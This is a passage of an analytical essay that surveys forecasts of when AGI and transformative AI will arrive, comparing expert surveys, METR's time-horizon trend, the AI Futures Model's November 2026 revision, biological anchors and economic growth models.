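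Changes in the forecasts over time are more trustworthy than the dates themselves. AI Impacts has kept the questions nearly identical, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so any bias from the wording should be about the same each time. Of the two question formats used in 2023, even the one that produced the later forecast gave a shorter wait than the combined forecast had in 2022.

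Still, it isn't clear what researchers had changed their minds about. AI Impacts also asked about specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI forecast came 13 years closer, but forecasts for the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys came only one year closer on average, and 11 of them moved further away. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and it may have changed researchers' general expectations about AI more than their views on any particular ability.

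### A panel that forecasts its own verdict

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, exceeds the 2025 performance of a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote on the same page instead defines AGI as a commercial system that beats the top human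 performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This discrepancy probably explains why people who quote the forecast don't always describe the same event.

The panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, which is not a direct prediction of when it will exist. The median expert said 80%. If the panel does agree by then, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047. Both dates assume the panel agrees before 2100, so the overall medians are later.

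A vote is a reasonable way to settle a question that no single test can answer, but the result depends partly on how the panellists define AGI. If they disagree about the definition as much as other people do, a majority might not agree that a system is AGI until years after it was built.

The institute had a worse version of this problem in its first wave, in the summer of 2025. It described a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would say that the world most closely resembled it. The average expert said 23%. The institute initially reported this as experts giving the rapid scenario a 23% chance, which is a different claim. A panellist who was certain that 23 people in 100 would vote for "rapid" and the rest for something slower would also have answered 23%. Yet she might think there was almost no chance of a world that most people would call rapid.

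After critics, including the blogger titotal, objected, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Both now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose a scenario that matches some of the claims in the description. "Some" is also important, because the scenario can be the closest match without coming true in full. The AGI question in the eighth wave is better because it asks for the probability of a definite event, even though the event is a vote.

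Medians also don't show how much the panel disagrees. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%.

The panel expects narrower abilities much sooner than AGI. In the eighth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. The experts forecast AGI about 20 years after this software milestone, which would mean a long period in which AI is powerful but limited.

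Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and earn points for accuracy, uses tests to settle its two AGI questions. The weaker milestone requires a single system to pass a text-only Turing test (in which judges have to tell it from a person), do well at language comprehension and school mathematics, and learn an old Atari game. The stronger one requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a model car from instructions, and score highly on tests of knowledge and programming. Slow progress in robotics could therefore delay the stronger milestone even if AI had taken over every office job, while a system could pass the weaker one without changing the economy. A Metaculus date for "AGI" could come from either question, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which.

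### What forecasters expect AI to change

All these questions are about ability. The surveys say less about when AI will transform the world, but three sets of results help.

In the AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress worldwide would be dramatically faster within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would be within 30 years. The survey also described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and progress becomes more than ten times as fast in under five years, and the median respondent gave about an even chance that this argument was broadly correct. So the typical researcher thinks the world might not be transformed until long after machines can do everything better than people. Thezvi finds this hard to understand, since it seems obvious to him that such machines would make progress ten times as fast.

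The LEAP panel used the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, a "technology of the century", agriculture is at level 9, and the rise of humans is at level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 in 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. Level 8 is roughly what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "transformative", and level 9 is close to Karnofsky's higher bar. On that reading, experts put the chance of TAI by 2040 at about 35%.

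This 35% is higher than the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by the same panel's forecasts, which give an 80% chance of AGI this century, with a quarter of that falling by 2039. The experts therefore seem to think that AI could matter as much as agriculture before it can do nearly all desk work. This is only weak support for the view that large effects can come first, because the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians. Averages are often higher because a few people give very high probabilities. Requiring a majority vote may also have made the AGI dates later.

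Economists are more sceptical about transformation. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. They described three levels of AI ability the world might reach by 2030, and asked how likely each was and what the American economy would look like under each.

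In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, can finish years of research in months or days, and is as cheap and reliable as people are now. The rapid scenario is therefore close to strong AGI with capable robots.

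On average, economists gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. Yet the median forecast in every group was that the economy would grow by 2.5% a year, only slightly faster than the 2% or so in standard medium-term forecasts. Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5%, and the experts taken together expected about 4%. An economy doubles in 28 years at 2.5% growth and in 20 years at 3.5%. Experts also expected the share of adults who work or are looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 in the rapid scenario. They attributed about half of that drop, or roughly 10 million lost jobs, to AI.

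These would be big changes, but as Karger and his colleagues note, they have precedents, such as growth after the Second World War. The economists cited slow adoption, policy responses, infrastructure bottlenecks and the history of earlier technologies. Their position resembles that of the sceptics in the previous section, who expect AGI soon but a transformed world only later. It faces the same objection, that 3.5% growth is hard to reconcile with machines that do years of research in days. Either the economists expect those machines to go largely unused, or they think research adds much less to growth than most people suppose, or they didn't take the scenario's description entirely literally. Their forecasts also varied much more in this scenario than in general, which suggests they were less sure what would happen if AI became that capable.

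Growth is also an incomplete measure of transformation, since a weapon that changed the balance of power might barely affect GDP.

### A lower bar, and a much earlier date

A Cybernews poll from October 2026 gave far earlier dates. The 103 respondents had published or contributed to AI papers, including papers that hadn't been peer reviewed. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. In total, 66% thought it would exist by about the end of 2031.

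The poll was small, and its definition of AGI was much looser than the institute's. AGI meant a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it hadn't been trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. "A wide range" could mean most office work or ten school subjects, so someone impressed by the best current models could reasonably say those models qualify.

In the same poll, 52.4% of respondents said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, which makes the dates harder to interpret. At least 18% must have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that AGI already exists or will within five years. Some of them may expect the breakthrough soon, but others may have had a stronger kind of AGI in mind when they answered the question about breakthroughs.

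### The results side by side

The table lists events from most to least demanding, except the last row, which is about effects instead of ability. HLMI and FAOL are about equally demanding.

| Event | Who answered | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAOL: machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, October 2023 (Grace and colleagues) and December 2024 (Portfolio) | 50% by 2116, then 50% by 2098 | Came after questions about jobs that are hard to automate |
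| HLMI: machines can do every task better and more cheaply | The same surveys | 50% by 2047, then 50% by 2042 | Moves by 17 years with the format of the question |
| Rapid scenario: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 | Economists, published March 2026 (Karger and colleagues) | If it happens, growth of 3.5% a year | Gives no arrival date for transformation |
| AGI: AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | AI experts and superforecasters, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 80% before 2100; if so, median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters | Depends on a majority vote |
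| AGI: AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a trained person | 103 AI researchers, October 2026 (Playtech) | 22% say it exists; 66% expect it within five years or say it exists | Small poll, vague definition |
| AI succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | AI experts and superforecasters, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Median of 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters | Covers one kind of work |
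| AI matters at least as much as agriculture in 2040 | The same panel | 35% for experts, 31.5% for superforecasters | The levels are a matter of judgement |

These forecasts give the easier milestone a later date, which wouldn't happen if all the respondents had the same expectations about the future. HLMI includes plumbing, surgery and every other physical task, while the institute's AGI only has to do desk work and can cost five times as much as a person. Yet the AI Impacts respondents put HLMI at 2042, and the LEAP experts put the institute's AGI at 2050 or later, even though they answered more than a year afterwards and had seen much better models. Part of the difference may come from the vote, but much of it probably comes from who was answering.

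### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

The AI Impacts surveys may over-represent people with strong views, since only 15% of those invited took part in 2023 and about 10% in December 2024. Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in *FAQ* that this matters less than critics think. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts paid participants around $50 each so that it wouldn't hear only from enthusiasts. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Most of her evidence, however, is about forecasts of risk and is less directly relevant to forecasts of dates.

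The known gaps in the sample mostly suggest that the true average is a little earlier than the survey found. Researchers who took their first degrees in Asia expect HLMI sooner, but they were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited. Staff of the leading AI companies also seem to expect faster change, and they are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts uses to find people. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and found that the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those in the leading laboratories.

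People who think AI has great potential are more likely to become AI researchers. This biases the results in the other direction, and higher response rates would not remove the bias. Grace and her colleagues acknowledge that these researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and Grace says the results should be treated as rough estimates.

Superforecasters provide a partial check on the experts, since they earned their status by forecasting other things and have less of a professional stake in AI. In the LEAP panel, their answers are very close to the experts', with AGI dates three years apart and almost the same distribution for 2040. This agreement is mildly reassuring, although the two groups may agree because they read the same experts.

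Leaders of AI companies tend to give the most dramatic forecasts. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, and Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that whole classes of jobs would disappear. Portfolio notes that the median LEAP expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. These leaders see unreleased models first, so they may know something others don't. But they also raise large sums from investors who must believe the technology will soon be extremely valuable, and a chief executive who said AGI was 30 years away would have trouble recruiting. A warning of mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as marketing, because it is awkward for a company that wants to avoid regulation, but investors can also take it as a sign of how much work the product might replace.

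Academics and economists have incentives too. A professor may look more foolish for wrongly predicting a revolution than for wrongly predicting little change, a mistake many colleagues would share. Economists also learn to start from historical growth rates, which has usually worked well but would fail badly if AI's effect on growth resembled that of the industrial revolution.

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, opinions differed far more within each group than between groups, and the median employee of an AI company expected about the same overall growth as the median economist. Deciding which of these professions to believe would therefore probably settle less than a planner might expect. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less from different beliefs about how soon such AI would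 arrive.

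## What trend lines and models say

Some forecasters calculate a date instead of polling people for their guesses. They start from something they can already measure, such as the length of tasks AI can complete, the computing power used to train it, or how fast an AI company improves its models. They still have to judge what to measure and how much of it would be enough, so the results are less objective than they look. Most of these calculations estimate when AI will automate programming or AI research. Estimating when strong AGI or a transformed economy would follow takes further assumptions, and forecasters disagree most about those.

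### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known trend line. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon therefore measures how hard a task AI can do, not how long it can keep working. AI is usually several times faster than people at the tasks it completes.

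To find the lengths, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and asks them to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate if it has no reliable ones. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. In an analysis of its own method, METR (2026) describes a set of about 230 tasks, which take people anything from a second to more than 20 hours. It fits this curve to each model's results:

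p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. The model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and its 80% horizon about 3.1 hours, which implies a β of about 0.85. On that curve, it would succeed at 91% of one-hour tasks, 32% of 40-hour tasks and less than 2% of 2,000-hour tasks.

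A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about two and a quarter hours. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the date at which it reaches any target is

date = now + doubling time × log2(target ÷ current horizon).

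Suppose the target is 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon has to grow 125-fold, which takes about seven doublings. At four months per doubling, it would reach the target 28 months after March 2026, in mid-2028. At seven months per doubling, it would take 49 months, until spring 2030. Starting from the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, it would take a little over nine doublings, which moves the dates to spring 2029 and summer 2031.

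| Target | 50% success, doubling every 4 months | 50% success, doubling every 7 months | 80% success, doubling every 4 months | 80% success, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 | Early 2028 | Summer 2029 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | Summer 2028 | Spring 2030 | Spring 2029 | Summer 2031 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | Summer 2029 | Early 2032 | Summer 2030 | Summer 2033 |

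METR originally estimated the doubling time at seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reported that growth had sped up to about tenfold a year by early 2026, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted that the pace would probably drop again in 2026 or 2027. The reason it gave was that companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind their coding models, and couldn't keep increasing it so fast once it took up a sizeable share of their computing budgets.

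That slowdown hadn't shown up by November 2026, when METR published new results with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is still about 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours and we count from Astra's release in September, the formula gives a one-year horizon in spring 2028, slightly earlier than the calculation from March. The slower trend already looks out of date, because *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that it would have put the best horizon at somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

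### Noise in the measurements

METR's estimates of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the task set it used until November, because the set had too few tasks that the best models failed. METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

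The estimate also depends on choices that METR could reasonably have made differently. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7. Surprisingly, the horizon also fell, to 9 hours, when METR counted the model as passing every task under 15 minutes. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve drops below 50% at a longer task length. The task lengths are uncertain too. METR thinks that four in five of its experts' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

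These errors affect the date less than they seem to, because the formula uses the logarithm of the horizon. Going from 5 to 66 hours takes fewer than four doublings, so the whole interval shifts the date by only 15 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and by about two years if it doubles every seven.

A statistical problem with the trend itself could matter more. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. He found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model good enough for the 3-minute tasks is therefore nearly good enough for the 30-minute ones, but the next tenfold jump, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, is much harder. Some of the rapid growth in horizons before 2025 may have come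 from models passing through the range where longer tasks are barely harder.

Fithian's result doesn't explain the growth since then. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of about 40 minutes in December 2024, already beyond the flat stretch. Reaching Astra's 40 hours took about six doublings in 21 months, or around three and a half months each. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but it suggests that the fast trend is real for work of this kind.

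### How well the tasks represent real work

METR says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do any job, because its tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and almost entirely about software. Its experts also start each task without prior context, so what they do in eight hours is closer to a new hire's day of work than to an experienced employee's. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In the formula, a type of work with a horizon 100 times shorter would reach any given target two to four years later.

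Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that because of flaws in METR's benchmark, it provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He points out that the tasks rarely involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes that can't be undone. He also objects that METR timed very few people and drew them from its own circle. This could make all the time horizons too long or too short, but it wouldn't by itself create a trend, because METR compares every model with the same human times.

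We can now partly check the trend against real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users.

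Fitting METR's curve to those four percentages gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October 2026. The horizon on real tasks therefore doubled every five months, nearly as fast as METR's trend, but it is almost 20 times shorter than Astra's horizon on METR's tasks. At that rate, it would reach a working year in late 2030. These figures are only a rough indication, because each date's curve is fitted to just two data points.

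The same fit shows much less AI progress at higher reliability. The 80% horizon would have risen only from about 13 minutes to 16, because success improved more on the long tasks than on the short ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, gives this result great weight and argues that OpenAI's real 80% horizon has grown far more slowly since June than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario predicts, and that the gap is widening.

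*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a new METR study by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), covers some tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is part of AI research, so the result on test design is relevant to the automation of research as well as to strong AGI.

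Even a perfect measurement wouldn't tell us which horizon is long enough. One could argue that a year is plenty, because few people work longer than that without asking for direction, or that AI needs no particular horizon, because a project that takes one person ten years might be split into thousands of small tasks. Or perhaps the abilities that matter, such as learning on the job, don't show up in any clearly specified task, so a model could have a ten-year horizon in software and still be unable to run a café. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made this last argument in 2025, when people were reading METR's first chart as proof that AGI was five years away. A horizon calculation can therefore estimate fairly well when powerful software AI will arrive, but it gives only an uncertain earliest date for strong AGI.

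### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, tries to fill in what happens after AI becomes good at software. The central quantity in its model is effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. More chips and more research both increase it. The modellers first estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. As AI takes over coding, and later the choice of which experiments to run, effective compute grows faster. The model follows this feedback loop through three further milestones:

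- a superhuman AI researcher, good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI
- top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks
- superintelligence, which is far beyond people.

Top-expert-dominating AI is a slightly stricter version of strong AGI, and the superhuman researcher could still be a case of TAI with limited generality.

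At first, the project used METR's horizons to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has huge weaknesses, because nobody knows which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether horizons should grow faster than exponentially. If horizons do grow that fast, the dates in the table above are too late.

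In August 2026, the project therefore added two other measures. One is the annual revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on an index of AI capability. The modellers guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn and estimate when revenue will reach that amount. The other measure, which they prefer, is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1.

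Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the uplift was 2 in August 2026, that its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder arrives at an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess grows from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028. If the uplift in August was only 1.5, one more doubling is needed, which delays the date to autumn 2028. The doubling time matters more, and it came largely from surveys in which Anthropic's employees judged their own productivity. The estimated growth rate may still be right if they exaggerate by a constant factor, but not if they exaggerate more as they grow fonder of the tools.

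The project revised its forecasts several times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Horizons were doubling faster than they had thought. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

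The forecasts moved only slightly in August. Halstead, publishing his own for the first time, gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The model's figures were 70% and nearly 90%, but he thought it was overconfident. It leaves out, for example, possible data shortages, which would slow progress, and AI's help in designing and making chips, which would speed it up.

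### The November 2026 revision

The forecasts changed a lot three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much.

The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation into how AI was affecting research at the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI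 and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead.

METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In even the most aggressive version of their model, such a speedup by November had less than a 4% chance. They responded by trying several simple extrapolations and keeping only the runs of the full model that matched the new estimate.

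| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste (skill at choosing experiments), extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extra speedup from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
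| Speedup that staff report in their own work, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

A simple model by Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could speed up its own development, also gave a date of 2027, but only if better software alone can keep that development accelerating.

The methods agree closely, but they aren't independent. Most start from the same company's recent past, and if one person overestimated Anthropic's speedup, several of the dates are too early. The earliest date is the least convincing because it comes from the small fraction of runs that were very unlikely under the model. The forecast failed so badly that the model may also be wrong about what happens next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion.

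Outsiders can't check the evidence behind the revision very well either. Anthropic was free to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure is 1.3 and AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, AI is adding only about 20% to the pace of progress. The 1.9-fold figure also comes from Anthropic's own version of a capability index, and an index of benchmarks may favour the clearly specified tasks that AI is already good at.

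Still, the assessment gives a rough idea of the share of research AI can speed up, which the bottleneck formula in the second section lacked. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that were true, and progress went only 1.7 times as fast, AI would be speeding up about 45% of the work. If their real productivity gain was threefold, the share would be about 62%. In both cases, making AI infinitely fast at those tasks would make research less than three times as fast. Anything like an explosion would require AI to take over the remaining work too, such as choosing research directions. This is why METR's findings on judgment, published ten days after the new forecasts, matter so much for them.

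Lifland and his colleagues could reply that AI has been taking over more kinds of work every few months, and that it doesn't have to be good at philosophy to run a laboratory. They may be right about the direction but wrong about the year. In their grading of *AI 2027*, updated in July, progress on its measurable predictions was running at only about 75% of the scenario's pace, but they now put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. A planner shouldn't ignore the November forecast, but shouldn't let it replace every earlier one either, because so much of it depends on a single, heavily redacted assessment.

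### Biological anchors

Before researchers had time horizons to extrapolate, the most detailed forecasts came from comparing AI with the brain. In her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and when someone would be able and willing to pay for it.

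Cotra's lowest anchor for the computation needed to train transformative AI was the computation a person's brain does in growing to adulthood. The brain performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a person reaches the age of 30 after about 10^9 seconds, which gives about 10^24 operations. Her highest anchor was all the computation done by nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 operations. Between these were estimates based on the size of the human genome and on how much data a neural network as large as the brain might need. She weighted the anchors to produce a probability distribution over the computation required, then projected how quickly algorithms would improve, chips would get cheaper and budgets would grow. The median date at which the training run became affordable was around 2050.

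The most obvious objection was to the range of 17 orders of magnitude. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in 2021 that we can infer almost nothing about a machine's use of computation from the brain's, because the two work so differently. One new algorithm could change the requirement enormously, and nobody could predict its date from trends in chip prices.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research might be enough, and that developers could train it on fairly short tasks, which takes much less computation. She had also underestimated progress in algorithms, assuming that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the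 requirement 16-fold, while halving every eight months cuts it more than 30,000-fold.

The report still shaped the models that followed it. The AI Futures Model also converts chips and algorithms into a single quantity and estimates how much of it a milestone requires. It bases that estimate on what current AI can do, which is probably a better guide than the brain, although it makes the forecast dates jump whenever a surprising AI system comes out.

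### Models of automation and growth

None of these methods says when AI will transform the economy. Economic models start from the fact that a country can't quickly produce more workers, but it can build more machines. In a standard textbook model with a constant workforce, long-run growth is

g = a / (1 − α),

where a is the rate at which technology improves and α is the share of production that comes from machines and other things we can build more of. If a is 1.3% a year and α is 35%, the economy grows by 2%. Automation raises α. At 70% growth is 4.3%, and at 90% it is 13%. As α approaches 100%, growth has no upper limit in the model, because machines can then make more machines without waiting for anyone.

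If AI also does research, a rises too, and the two effects reinforce each other. But the textbook formula applies only where cheap machine work can partly make up for scarce human work. Where it can't, the bottleneck formula applies, and growth stays lower until AI can do the last few tasks.

Davidson built a model of this kind for Open Philanthropy in 2023, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them. In the model, more effective compute automates more tasks. The automated work then increases output and speeds up research on chips and software, which produces more effective compute. His median estimate for takeoff was about three years. The model is most useful for estimating the interval between TAI with limited generality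 and strong AGI, which planners usually have to guess. It is less useful for predicting when strong AGI will arrive, because he took his estimate of the computation needed for it largely from biological anchors.

Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, adds investors who look ahead and divide the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of tasks. Economic growth accelerates well before AI can do every task, and because investors foresee this, optimal spending on AI in the model is far higher than actual spending today. Either the world is passing up an enormous profit, or real investors doubt that the automation will happen, or the model leaves out too many obstacles. Epoch presents GATE as a way to explore how automation and investment affect each other, so it would be a mistake to treat its results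 as a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.

Ege Erdil, who helped build GATE, thinks AI's effects could be enormous, but he expected them much later than most people who share that view. *The Case for Multi-Decade AI Timelines*, which he wrote for Epoch in April 2025, gives 2045 as his median date for the full automation of remote work. He doubted that AI could speed up its own development much by improving software alone, because experiments also need chips. He also didn't think AI was close to the abilities that make a remote worker useful, such as carrying out a long plan and using common sense in unfamiliar situations. These tasks feel easy to us because our ancestors evolved to do them over a very long time, but they may take far more computation than playing chess or writing code. He expected AI to gain these abilities over decades, as the whole economy built more chips and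 collected more data.

Erdil wrote this before most of the 2026 evidence appeared. METR's assessment of Anthropic counts against his view of research, since progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. It doesn't refute him, because Anthropic's total supply of chips for experiments could still become the bottleneck once progress reaches three or four times the old pace. The repeated orders and impersonations at the Stockholm café suggest that his point about common sense has held up better.

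### Where the methods disagree about strong AGI

| Method | What it dates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons on METR's tasks | AI that does a year-long software task | 2028–2031 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that replaces the best AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| The same | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Biological anchors | An affordable transformative model | About 2050, then 2040 in Cotra's revision |
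| Davidson's takeoff model | The interval from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | About three years |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |

All these forecasts assume that computing power will keep growing for years, uninterrupted by a war, a financial crash or a strict international agreement. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive for a voluntary slowdown. If they do slow down, the early dates will be wrong even if the models behind them are otherwise sound.

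The newer methods also agree that AI will probably do very long software projects by about 2030. They differ on how much automated researchers could do about AI's remaining weaknesses. In the AI Futures Model, superhuman AI researchers quickly fix these weaknesses, so strong AGI follows automated research within a year or so. Erdil would expect many of them to remain until the world had far more chips and far more data from real work, which research alone can't supply.

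The next year or two should provide some evidence. If Lifland and his colleagues are right, the speedup from AI at Anthropic should keep rising from 1.7 times, even if the company's stock of chips grows no faster than before, and models should soon start designing tests that METR's staff want to use. If Erdil is right, the speedup should level off at a few times the old pace, while time horizons on well-specified software tasks keep doubling and the success rate on messy work rises slowly.

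## How earlier forecasts turned out

A planner who can't wait a year or two for that evidence can look at how earlier forecasts did, since many have now reached their target dates. Most underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests and how much money it would earn, but the boldest forecasts of something like strong AGI have failed or are running late.

### How to check a record

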